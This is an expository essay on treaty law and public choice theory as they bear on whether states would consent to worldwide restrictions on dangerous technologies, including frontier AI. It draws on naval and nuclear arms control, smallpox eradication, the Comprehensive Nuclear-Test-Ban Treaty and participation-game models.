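# Public Choice and the Feasibility of Global Consent to Restrictions on Technology

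## What does restricting a technology worldwide require of states?

States have tried for at least a century to limit technologies by agreement, including battleships, nuclear missiles and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In 2025 and 2026, governments, companies and researchers have argued over whether to also restrict frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time. A restrictive regime is an international arrangement under which states give up or limit the development, possession or use of a technology. Some technologies look so dangerous that a regime would have to cover every country able to build them. But a treaty binds only the states that accept it, so such a regime depends on whether enough of them would. Treaty law provides part of the answer. Much of the rest comes from public choice, the study of political decisions that assumes voters, officials and governments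 follow their own interests, as buyers and sellers do.

The Washington Naval Treaty, in force from 1923, required the leading naval powers to stop enlarging their fleets of large warships, and each had to decide without knowing whether the others would stop. A navy that held back while its rivals kept building would be worse off than with no treaty. The leading powers joined anyway, and then several of them cheated. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, report that the United States converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons where the treaty allowed 33,000, and that the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent larger than Japan had announced. American officials missed most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics kept them from responding effectively to the ones they knew of or suspected.

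### Participation, compliance and depth

Participation is whether a state joins an agreement. Compliance is whether a state that has joined does what the agreement requires. Depth is how much the agreement requires beyond what states would do anyway. People who argue about treaties often confuse these, but a treaty that every country joins and complies with can still change nothing if it has no depth.

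In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, the economist Scott Barrett puts participation before compliance and argues that a treaty able to deter withdrawal can also deter cheating. Only parties have to comply, and they can usually leave after giving proper notice, so rules against cheating mean little if states can leave without penalty. The worst cheating a treaty needs to deter is a member behaving exactly as it would if it had never joined. If the other members can credibly threaten a punishment large enough to keep a state from leaving, the same threat will deter that cheating too. Smaller punishments, which are more credible, are enough to deter lesser cheating.

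This works only where other states can detect cheating. A state has to announce that it is withdrawing from an agreement, but it can cheat in secret, as Japan did in its shipyards. So verifying that states are keeping an agreement remains a problem even after all of them have joined.

Depth, the least familiar of these ideas, came out of a dispute in the 1990s with what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom called the managerial school, whose members included the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes. They had observed that states mostly keep their treaties, with little enforcement. They attributed most failures to vague wording, a lack of administrative capacity, or social and economic changes that nobody controls, and concluded that help and consultation should work better than punishment.

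Downs and colleagues agreed that states mostly comply with their treaties, but not that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals hurts school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She doesn't notice that her own orchestras switched to easier pieces. States also choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

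Downs and colleagues' evidence from arms control is fairly strong. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, between the United States and the Soviet Union, froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing level but let submarine-launched missiles increase. The second agreement, SALT II, allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Promises like these are easy to keep. The later START agreement is better evidence for the other side, since it cut strategic delivery vehicles by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues discount it because the Soviet system was collapsing at the time. That is reasonable, but it shows how much any measure of an agreement's depth depends on a guess about what states would have done without it.

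They also built a small model of why depth needs enforcement. Two states start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to equal cuts. If one cheats, the other suspends the agreement for T periods. Write C for what a state gets in each period while both comply, D for what it gets in the period when it cheats, N for what it gets when there is no cooperation, and δ for the weight it gives to next period's gains relative to this period's. The threat of suspension works when

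D − C ≤ (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)(C − N).

As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating once grows faster than what the cheater loses during the suspension. In the example, with δ at 0.95, a threat to suspend for two periods is enough to support a 5 percent cut. Even a threat to suspend forever supports a cut of at most about 37 percent.

Those numbers depend on the assumed payoffs, so the 37 percent figure doesn't transfer to weapons, though the general pattern does. If anything, the model's result is too optimistic for a technology whose first owner could dominate everyone else, because the punishment periods might never arrive.

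Negotiators must choose between what Barrett calls "narrow but deep" treaties, in which a few countries each do a lot, and "broad but shallow" ones, in which many countries each do a little. He favours the broad and shallow kind for problems like climate change, where spreading the work over more countries lowers the total cost. That advice is less reassuring for a technology that a single state outside the treaty could use to defeat the restrictions. Even a treaty with many parties may require a real sacrifice from very few of them, because a ban takes almost nothing from a state with no programme but may take a great deal from the leading developer.

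### How a state consents

Most of the legal rules come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980. Much of it wrote down existing customary law, as LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* notes, so many of its rules also apply to states that never joined.

A treaty usually starts at a conference, where two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt the text unless they choose a different rule. Adoption fixes the wording but binds no state. States then sign the treaty, and signature alone can bind them if the treaty provides for that. Bradley's *Treaty Signature* explains that in modern practice states often consent later, through a separate act of ratification. For a treaty among many states, this typically means depositing a document with a body such as the United Nations. Lawyers call a signature that still needs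 ratification a simple signature. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* describes it as a way to authenticate the text and show willingness to continue the treaty-making process.

A simple signature only obliges a state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join. A government can therefore publicly sign a ban and never ratify it.

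A state that ratifies a treaty may not be bound by it right away. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, it enters into force only when all the negotiating states have consented. Drafters can replace that default with a minimum participation clause, which delays entry into force until a stated number or set of states has joined. The clause protects early joiners from being the only ones restricted, but it can also let a state whose membership is essential prevent the treaty from taking effect.

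The central rule for a state that stays out is Article 34, under which a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. A treaty can impose a duty on such a state only if the parties intend it and the state expressly accepts the duty in writing. The legal commentary *Article 34* traces the rule to the sovereignty and independence of states, and adds that it is not absolute. For example, a treaty rule can become customary law and so bind states outside the treaty. That process is slow and uncertain, which is a problem when the technology is developing quickly.

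A state can join a treaty without accepting all of it by making a reservation, a unilateral statement that excludes or changes the effect of certain provisions for that state. The United Nations convention allows reservations unless the treaty prohibits them or they conflict with its object and purpose. By default, a state that does not object to a reservation within twelve months is treated as having accepted it. States drafting a ban on a dangerous technology would probably want to prohibit reservations to its core terms, but some governments that would have joined with a reservation would then stay out.

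States can also leave a treaty. Many arms control treaties contain a withdrawal clause, and a state that follows it is free of future obligations once the withdrawal takes effect. Where a treaty has no such clause, withdrawal is lawful only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must then give at least twelve months' notice. A state may also suspend a treaty for itself if another party seriously breaches it and the treaty is of a kind where one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others. Disarmament treaties are the obvious example, since no government wants to stay disarmed while a rival rearms.

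Under the convention, an amendment does not bind a party that rejects it unless the treaty sets a different rule. A regime that has to tighten its limits as the technology improves may therefore need new consent each time, which gives every member another chance to refuse. The convention also voids any treaty that a state concluded because of a threat or use of force in violation of the United Nations Charter, but this rule does not mention economic pressure.

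### No one to enforce the contract

A private contract works partly because a court can enforce it against someone who regrets signing. Barrett argues that such an enforcer would solve even the hardest version of the cooperation problem, the one-round prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. The International Court of Justice can put pressure on a government, but no institution has the power to step in for the common good and make it comply. Barrett therefore calls participation voluntary in a second sense, because a state that has chosen to join still chooses, in practice, whether to obey.

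The other parties to a treaty have to punish violations themselves, which usually hurts them too. A state that cuts off trade loses income from its exports, and abandoning the treaty brings back the danger it was meant to remove. Bigger violations call for bigger punishments, which hurt the punishers more, so threats to impose them are harder to believe. Downs and colleagues add that a punishment deters if it takes away at least what the cheater gained, whether or not it matches the harm done. The American response to Japan's cruisers took away less than Japan had gained.

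### What public choice adds

Public choice assumes that people in politics have the same motives as people buying a car or a house, according to Econlib, an online economics library. Voters support the candidates and measures that they think will make them better off, bureaucrats try to advance their careers, and politicians want to win office. The assumption is compatible with people caring about their families and communities. James Buchanan, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1986 largely for this work, thought that critics had exaggerated it. In the passage of his Nobel lecture that Cafe Hayek (2017) quotes, he assumes only that economic self-interest is one of the things a person values, not necessarily the main one.

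Buchanan also treated politics as a form of exchange. According to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech*, he took from the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell the idea of basing tax and spending decisions on unanimity, which extends voluntary trade between two people to a whole society. He and Gordon Tullock worked out the logic in a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, online as Econlib's *The Rule of Unanimity*. Nobody can directly compare one person's gain with another's loss, so an outside expert cannot test whether a change is an improvement. Unanimous agreement can serve as the test, because each person who agrees presumably expects to be no worse off.

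The test allows for payments. In the chapter's example, a factory's smoke damages nearby houses. If the damage exceeds the cost of stopping it, the homeowners can contribute enough to pay for cleaner equipment, and both sides will agree. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that if no such deal is possible even when bargaining costs nothing, the problem was only apparent. By the same reasoning, states that gain from a ban should be able to compensate those that lose from it. If a state refuses every offer the others are willing to make, that is some evidence that the ban does not benefit everyone.

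A state's refusal is weak evidence against a restriction, because bargaining takes time and effort. The state may refuse because it would lose or because it is holding out for better terms, and outsiders cannot tell which. For this reason, Buchanan and Tullock did not recommend unanimity for every decision. *Self-Governance, Robust Political Economy, and the Reform of Public Administration* (Tarko 2021) restates their reasoning as a tradeoff. Requiring more people to agree reduces the harm to those who disagree, but makes a decision slower and harder to reach. A sensible group chooses the level of agreement that keeps the harm and effort combined as low as possible, which is usually less than unanimity. Its members might even agree unanimously in advance to let a majority make later decisions.

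States have mostly not agreed to be bound by collective decisions they oppose, apart from special cases such as the United Nations Security Council. Public choice theory suggests that people accept majority rule partly because they don't know which side of future votes they will be on. A leading nuclear or AI power, however, has a good idea how it would vote on restricting its own programme.

Moving from persons to states raises a further difficulty because governments consent on behalf of their countries. Under the Vienna Convention, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can act for the country in making a treaty. The state generally cannot escape the treaty later by arguing that its consent broke domestic law, unless the violation was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. Without this rule, no government could rely on another's signature. A signature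 therefore shows, at most, that those in charge expected to gain.

A state's citizens may disagree with their government about a restriction. Tarko describes the problem of concentrated benefits and dispersed costs, in which a small group with much at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have a little at stake. A few companies or military agencies that profit from a technology could block a restriction that most of the public would accept. A government could also sign a ban that most of its people oppose.

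So the first question for any worldwide restriction is whether enough states, acting through governments with interests of their own, can be persuaded to join. The second is whether the members can enforce it against states that refuse, using penalties, force or a higher authority, without doing more damage than the technology would have done.

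## How many states must join?

The number of states that must join depends on how their efforts combine. A public good is something that everyone enjoys whether or not they helped to provide it, such as clean air or the absence of a disease. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of what each person or country contributed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules for combining contributions matter in practice. Here xᵢ is the effort of country i, and X is the protection that all n countries get.

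- Total effort: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Cutting carbon emissions works roughly like this.
- Best shot: X is the largest of the xᵢ. If one country deflects an asteroid, everyone is safe.
- Weakest link: X is the smallest of the xᵢ. If each household on a low island builds the sea wall in front of its own land, the water comes in over the lowest stretch.

A climate treaty can work without Monaco because the result depends on countries' total effort, and an absent country subtracts only what it would have contributed. But when the result depends on the weakest link, a single country that does nothing cancels the work of all the rest.

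Theory predicts that weakest-link goods suffer least from free riders, meaning states that enjoy the benefit of others' restraint without restraining themselves. A household that skimps on its stretch of flood wall floods its own house, so it gains by matching its neighbours. With a best-shot good, everyone would rather wait for someone else to provide it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments in which players chose one after another, and the results strongly supported both predictions.

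Barrett's *Why cooperate?* sorts global problems along these lines, and his standard example of a weakest link is smallpox. As he explains in Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, the disease was killing over a million people a year when the eradication campaign began, almost all of them in poor countries. Rich countries gained too, because they could stop giving a vaccine that was costly and sometimes dangerous, but only once the virus was gone everywhere. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and if nobody had isolated that patient, the virus could have spread again.

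Countries where smallpox was endemic spent $200 million on the campaign and international donors spent $98 million, according to Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*. The United States, the largest donor, recovers its whole contribution every 26 days in avoided vaccination and health care costs. Despite these returns, the campaign struggled to raise money and nearly failed.

Smallpox was an easier kind of weakest-link problem because no government wanted to keep the disease. The countries that lagged behind mostly needed money and help. A state that stays out of a weapons ban, however, may do so because everyone else's restraint makes its own programme more valuable. Everyone's safety would still depend on the least careful state, but that state would no longer be harming itself by staying out. The experiments on free riding therefore offer little reassurance about weapons bans.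 Barrett covers agreements about what states ought not to do in a separate chapter on mutual restraint.

### Technologies for which one state is too many

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His hypothesis is that technology will eventually reach a level at which devastation becomes extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, states cannot reliably act together when vital security interests are at stake, and at least a few people would destroy everything if they could. He defines devastation as killing at least 15 percent of the world's population, or cutting world output by more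 than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability, and each would require a different set of states to join a restrictive regime. In "easy nukes", his Type-1 vulnerability, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people today, would want to do this and could not be deterred. Every state would therefore have to be both willing to take part and competent at policing. For a pathogen whose release could kill billions, Bostrom writes that it would be unacceptable for "even a single state" to lack the machinery to monitor and control its citizens. A well-governed country that refused because it valued privacy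 would, for this purpose, be like a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

"Safe first strike" (Type-2a) involves far fewer states. Whoever attacks first survives, so powerful governments have a reason to attack even though they would all prefer that nobody did. The relevant states might be two superpowers or a handful of countries with special capabilities. An agreement among them would be enough, but they would also give up the most by signing.

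A single rival that stays out of an agreement can do a lot of harm. In 1942, Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom asks what the leaders of the Manhattan Project would have done if the calculations had left a 1 percent chance of ending life on Earth and ten more years of study could have settled the matter. They would have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead with the test because they feared that Hitler wouldn't wait.

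In "worse global warming" (Type-2b), the harm comes from huge numbers of people each doing a little damage for ordinary reasons such as money. Bostrom guesses that saving less than 1 percent of income might tempt half the world's population. A regime against this kind of harm can work despite gaps, because the damage accumulates slowly and governments can penalise polluters afterwards. It can do without many of the small emitters as long as most of the large ones join.

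Even if every state joined, an agreement would not prevent the "surprising strangelets" scenario (Type-0), in which a physics experiment unexpectedly converts the planet into a different form of matter. Perfectly coordinated governments would still approve the experiment because they would think it safe.

So only some technologies require a regime that covers every state, and which ones do can change. Bostrom notes that a new invention may need special equipment and expertise for several years before an average person can use it. A treaty among five capable states might be adequate at the start of that period and nearly useless by the end. His remedy for the worst cases is much stronger global governance, combined with surveillance inside each state.

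### What a partial regime achieves

If some states stay out, the restricted activity can move to them, which economists call leakage. Opponents of a pause in AI development have warned that companies in the pausing countries could rent computers abroad, researchers impatient with safety rules could work remotely for foreign laboratories, and governments outside the pause could subsidise their own industries to get ahead. As the outsiders caught up, the members would face pressure to give up the restriction.

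Critics of technology restrictions also argue that careful states obey them while reckless ones keep developing the technology. Laser isotope separation, for example, could be a cheaper way to enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. If the United States or the United Nations banned it, companies like General Electric and Hitachi would stop working on it, but North Korea probably would not.

Bostrom uses the same technology, laser separation, to argue for restriction. He would discourage research into it because any method that needs less energy or a smaller plant makes it easier to build a bomb, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for that. Which side is right depends on how North Korea would get the method. Stopping foreign companies would slow North Korea if it had to rely on research they publish or parts they sell. But if it could develop the method by itself, the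 ban would mostly stop people who wanted to make electricity.

Leakage can do more damage than selection, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose ten countries have a dangerous programme. Eight are careful, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and two are reckless, each with a 5 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁸ × 0.95², or about 17 percent. If the careful countries stop and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95², or about 10 percent, even though the average remaining programme is much more dangerous. But if the ban also causes two new reckless programmes to start elsewhere, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁴, or nearly 19 percent, which is higher than with no ban even though eight programmes closed and only two opened.

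In this example, selection does no harm without leakage, but it could do harm if the careful countries had also been developing defences. Rules against dangerous biology might delay vaccines, for instance, and a reckless state would be less likely to produce them for everyone else. This is a serious objection to broad restrictions. It is weaker against narrow ones if governments can tell which research is dangerous, which critics doubt.

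The main argument for partial regimes is that they delay dangerous technologies, which leaves more time to develop protective ones. Bostrom favours slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. Even if every dangerous technology is bound to arrive eventually, it helps if the defence against it arrives first or soon after. Restrictions can also make things harder for states that never joined. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could sell DNA synthesis as a service, so that laboratories would not buy their own machines. If all the companies able to do this were in member countries, a laboratory elsewhere would have to go through them or build the equipment itself.

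Delaying a technology helps only if somebody uses the time gained. Bostrom concedes that delay does not solve a lasting vulnerability, especially where defences are much harder to develop than the weapon. The length of the delay also depends on how far behind the outsiders are, so estimates of the time gained by halting AI development in one or two countries vary. A partial regime looks most useful when outsiders depend on its members for equipment and knowledge and are far from being able to do without them.

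### What wider agreement costs

Each additional state that joins a regime removes a possible source of danger, but the others have to win its consent. *The Calculus of Consent* helps to weigh this benefit against that effort. It describes a tradeoff between the harm of being overruled, which Buchanan and Tullock called external costs, and the effort of reaching agreement, which they called decision-making costs.

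Suppose ten states belong to an organisation whose decisions bind all of them, and k of them must agree to each decision. A typical state loses (10 − k)² points from the risk of being overruled, because a rule that lets a few states decide for everyone can produce very bad decisions. It also loses k²/2 points from the effort of reaching a decision, because each signature is harder to get than the one before. The fourth column of the table adds these two losses.

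| States that must agree | Cost of being overruled | Cost of deciding | Total if outsiders are harmless | Total if each outsider does 4 points of harm | Total if each outsider does 10 points of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 57.5 | 87.5 |
| 6 | 16 | 18 | 34 | 50 | 74 |
| 7 | 9 | 24.5 | **33.5** | 45.5 | 63.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 32 | 36 | **44** | 56 |
| 9 | 1 | 40.5 | 41.5 | 45.5 | 51.5 |
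| 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | **50** |

The lowest-cost rule requires seven of the ten states to agree. Under unanimity, no state is overruled, but the extra bargaining makes the total cost 50% higher.

Now replace the organisation with a treaty. States that disagree stay outside and can go on developing the technology. They may still suffer from the members' decisions, for example by losing trade, so the first cost remains. But each outsider now also does h points of harm to a typical state, and the total becomes

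(10 − k)² + k²/2 + h(10 − k).

This is lowest at k = (20 + h)/3, up to the maximum of ten. When each outsider does 4 points of harm, the regime should wait for eight states. At 10 points, it should wait for all ten. The numbers are arbitrary, but for any costs with this general shape, more dangerous outsiders push the best rule toward unanimity. They also raise the total cost of every rule short of unanimity, so the states are worse off even if they choose the best rule.

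The example understates the cost of unanimity because it assumes that the cost of bargaining rises smoothly. The last state to sign can demand more than the others because it knows the agreement will fail without it. If this adds 20 points to the cost of getting all ten states, unanimity costs 70, and a rule of nine becomes the best choice again even when each outsider does 10 points of harm. Waiting for the tenth state would be worthwhile only if each outsider did more than 28.5 points of harm. A technology like Bostrom's "easy nukes" might be that harmful. For most others, negotiators should probably accept an outsider or two and look for ways to contain them.

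To avoid repeated bargaining, Buchanan and Tullock proposed that everyone agree in advance on a rule for later decisions that requires less than unanimity. This depends on people not knowing whom those decisions will hurt, a condition economists call a veil of uncertainty. In the models of *Transnational Public Goods* (2001), such arrangements can leave states better off than acting separately, even without an outside enforcer, when a good depends mainly on the smallest contributions. But the analysis starts from identical countries, so it applies poorly to a ban that would hurt some countries far more than others.

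States have never unanimously agreed to a constitution that lets two-thirds of them restrict a technology for the rest. Such a constitution would itself be a treaty, so it would bind only the states that joined. Governments that expected to be outvoted would refuse to join, because that single refusal would protect them from every later decision. The United Nations Charter comes closest to such a constitution, and the five permanent members of the Security Council kept a veto.

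A group can also include more of its members if it makes agreement easier to reach. Tarko gives the example of water users in West Basin, California, whom the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied. They relied on shared ideas of fairness to settle who had rights to the water, and formed associations to write the rules and monitor one another. States do some of this through permanent secretariats and regular conferences. But the water users had courts to settle their disputes, while states usually have to consent before an international court can hear a case.

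### One refusal among 190

A unanimity rule is fragile even when nearly everyone is willing. Suppose that each of 190 states accepts a treaty with probability 0.99, and that each decides independently. The chance that all of them accept is

0.99¹⁹⁰ ≈ 0.15.

Universal acceptance would therefore fail about 85 percent of the time, even though only about two states would refuse on average. For a 50 percent chance of universal acceptance, each state would have to be about 99.6 percent likely to accept, and few governments are that predictable.

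Holdouts refuse on purpose, either to obtain better terms or because they object to the regime, whereas the calculation treats refusals as accidents. Suppose a ban is worth 100 points to its supporters, and ten reluctant states would each accept as little as 5 points in compensation. The supporters could compensate all ten and still be 50 points ahead. But if each of the ten knows that its signature is essential and asks for 15, their demands total 150 and the ban fails, although every state could have gained from it.

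In practice, states do not decide independently, which can make universal acceptance much more likely. If every state followed the same leader, the chance of universal acceptance would be the leader's own 99 percent, compared with 15 percent if each state decided independently. Real cases lie somewhere in between, since allies often move together and a government may not want to be the only one refusing. Supporters can also pay reluctant states, as donors did for smallpox, and can ask more than once. If two states out of 190 refuse, persuading them is ordinary work for diplomats.

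Paying a government to join works best when it objects to the expense. A government that thinks it needs a weapon to survive may refuse any payment, and paying one holdout gives others a reason to hold out. States can follow one another out of an agreement as well as into it. Bostrom warns that holdouts and domestic opposition can delay an agreement for decades, and that by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind.

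### The 44 states of the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has had almost the same problem. Each party promises not to carry out any nuclear explosion, to prevent such explosions anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, and not to encourage or take part in anyone else's (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026).

A unanimity rule held up the treaty before it opened for signature. States negotiated it in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus, and the talks there ended without agreement on 9 August 1996, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026). Supporters then took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which could adopt it by vote. It passed on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, according to Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

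Changing the forum got around the consensus rule, but the treaty still enters into force only after 44 named states have ratified it, so each of them has a veto over the whole treaty. According to *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a background note in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, these were the countries that had nuclear weapons or the potential to make them, chosen from International Atomic Energy Agency data.

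Thirty years later, the treaty is still not in force. Tonga's ratification on 7 July 2026 brought the totals to 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026). Nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing. Islands Business' *Tonga ratifies global nuclear test ban treaty in Pacific milestone* lists the states that have not ratified as Russia, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, the United States, India, North Korea and Pakistan. India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes.

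Ratification is lower among the 44 listed states, whose participation matters most. Of the roughly 196 states that could join, 152 are not on the list, and 144 of those (95 percent) have ratified, compared with 80 percent of the 44. Most of the 144 gave up little by ratifying, since they had no means of testing a bomb. But even if each of the 44 had been as likely to ratify as the other states, and had decided independently, the chance of all 44 ratifying would have been only about one in ten.

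Their decisions were linked. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to "mirror" the United States, as the Arms Control Association put it. The first Trump administration had already said that it would not seek ratification. An American ratification would remove Russia's stated reason for staying out, so one change of policy in Washington might secure two of the nine missing ratifications. For now, Russia's withdrawal leaves the treaty further from entry into force than it was in 2022.

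The treaty looks much more successful when judged by how states behave. Countries have carried out over 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, says no state is openly violating the ban. The treaty does not explain the whole decline, because the United States had already stopped testing in 1992, four years before the vote. Still, this is some of the better evidence that a regime can restrain states without every essential member. Under the treaty, states that signed without ratifying have only an interim legal duty not to defeat its purpose, which offers little security against a government that has said it will not ratify.

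The restraint now looks less secure. Kimball reports that the United States has accused China and Russia of very small nuclear tests, which China denies, and that President Trump has threatened to resume American testing. Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty organisation, told the Russian journalist Elena Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* that a test by one major nuclear power would probably lead others to follow. One refusal can therefore undo restraint elsewhere, much as an escaped virus would undo a vaccination campaign, though it would do so through other governments' decisions to test rather than physically.

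The accusations are hard to settle because part of the verification system is unavailable. Floyd says that the monitoring network, now more than 90 percent complete, can detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb, anywhere in the world. The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, but Floyd expects that the sensors will never be able to detect the very smallest. For suspicious events below the threshold, the treaty lets inspectors visit the site. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries have been practising such an inspection in Namibia, but they cannot carry out a real one until the treaty enters into force.

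In hindsight, the rule of 44 looks like a mistake. A requirement of two-thirds of the list would have brought the treaty into force long ago, since 35 states meet it easily. But the drafters chose the stricter rule so that no potential nuclear power would have to give up tests while a rival remained free to carry them out. Under a looser rule, inspectors could have visited sites in the countries that ratified, but they still could not have visited a test site in China unless China joined.

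## Why do states stay out of agreements that would benefit them?

A state can want a treaty to succeed and still do better by staying out. Economists have studied this problem mostly in the case of pollution, using a model called the participation game. Each state first decides whether to join an agreement. The members then do whatever is best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. Nobody can force a state to join, and outsiders benefit from whatever the members achieve.

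### A game with 190 states

*Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements* (Karp and Sakamoto, 2018) describes a version of this problem simple enough to work by hand. The players limit pollution, but the arithmetic is the same for states that refrain from developing a technology.

Suppose that each of N identical states can restrain itself at a cost c, and that one state's restraint gives a benefit b to every state, including itself. Assume that

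b < c < Nb.

The first inequality means that a state loses more than it gains if it restrains itself alone. The second means that each state has a net gain if all N states restrain themselves.

If k states join the agreement and all of them restrain themselves, each member gets kb − c, so they will restrain themselves only if kb is greater than c. The smallest such k gives a self-enforcing agreement, one that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. If a member leaves, the others stop restraining themselves and the leaver loses its gain. If an outsider joins, it gives up c to receive an extra b, which is less. In any larger agreement, a member gains c − b by leaving, because the rest will continue to restrain themselves.

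With N = 190, b = 4 and c = 10, two members would each get 8 but lose 10, so the agreement needs at least three. Each of the three then gains 3 × 4 − 10 = 2, while each outsider gains 12. A fourth state that joined would gain 4 × 4 − 10 = 6 instead of 12. All 187 outsiders face this choice, so they all stay out, even though each state would gain 750 if all 190 joined.

The three members would rather be outsiders too. Since the states are identical, the model does not determine which three will join. It assumes that a state joins when it is indifferent between joining and staying out. Without that assumption, an agreement with no members would also be stable, because the first state to join would change nothing.

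Now suppose that restraint does much less good, with b = 0.067 and the same cost.

| | b = 4 | b = 0.067 |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the stable agreement | 3 | 150 |
| Gain to each member | 2 | 0.05 |
| Gain to each outsider | 12 | 10.05 |
| Gain to each state if all 190 took part | 750 | 2.73 |
| Share of the possible total gain achieved | 1.6% | 79% |

Paradoxically, most states in the participation game join the agreement when there is little to gain from it, and almost none join when there is a lot. In the second case, the 40 outsiders are better off than if everyone joined, so they would oppose any attempt to widen the agreement.

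Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reached a similar conclusion with two different models. Agreements in both achieve little when many countries share the resource. In one model, countries settle the membership and the terms together. In the other, they meet repeatedly and can use only punishments that they would not later want to renegotiate. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, restate his best-known result, that exactly three countries join if each further cut in pollution costs a country steadily more than the last and benefits rise in proportion to the total cut. This holds however steeply the costs rise. Barrett found that two countries join under a cost curve that other researchers had used for greenhouse gases.

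Real treaties are much bigger than this. Harstad reports in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* that the average environmental agreement has 25 members. Size alone doesn't refute the theory, because a large treaty can be shallow, as in the second column of the table. But Karp and Sakamoto point out that some large agreements have reduced pollution substantially, which is hard to explain with the simple game.

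### What would bring more states in

Several economists have changed one assumption of the game at a time to see whether participation rises. Karp and Simon proved that a stable agreement never has more than three members if benefits are proportional to the total cut and the cost of each further cut rises at a steady or increasing rate. When they dropped the assumption about costs, they found that an agreement of any size can be stable, including one with every country.

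In one of their examples, countries burn coal and could switch to gas or solar power. Each country that switches to solar gives every country 1 point and loses 5.2 itself, while each that switches to gas gives every country 0.5 and loses 0.6. If solar is the only alternative, six countries join. If gas is also available, an agreement of ten can hold. All ten use solar, and each gains 10 − 5.2 = 4.8. If one leaves, the other nine do slightly better by switching to gas, so the leaver gets 9 × 0.5 = 4.5, less than it would get by staying. The agreement can be larger because members would switch to gas if one left. But an agreement of only two countries using gas is also stable, so the larger one may never form.

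Reaching 190 countries this way is much harder. In another example, the cost of each further cut rises at a steady rate, then at a slower steady rate. For all N countries to stay in, the second rate can be at most 1/(N − 2)² of the first. With 190 countries, that is less than 1/35,000. Karp and Simon have shown that small agreements are not inevitable, but this gives little reason to expect a worldwide one. They also report that laboratory tests of the simplest game moderately support the prediction of low participation.

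Karp and Sakamoto changed a different assumption, that states play only once. Return to the example with b = 4 and suppose that all 190 states have joined, so each gets 750 in every round. A state that leaves gets 756 in that round, a gain of 6. The other 189 still get 746 each. They will dissolve the agreement in response only if they expect new negotiations to bring them at least that much on average. The harshest believable punishment therefore costs the leaver 4 points in each later round. With δ again standing for the weight a state gives to the next round relative to this one, leaving does not pay if

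6 ≤ 4(δ + δ² + δ³ + …),

which is true when δ is at least 0.6. In general, full participation can last if δ is greater than 1 − b/c. When b is 0.067, that means a δ above 0.993. Repeated play therefore reverses the paradox, since a universal agreement is now easier to sustain when restraint does more good.

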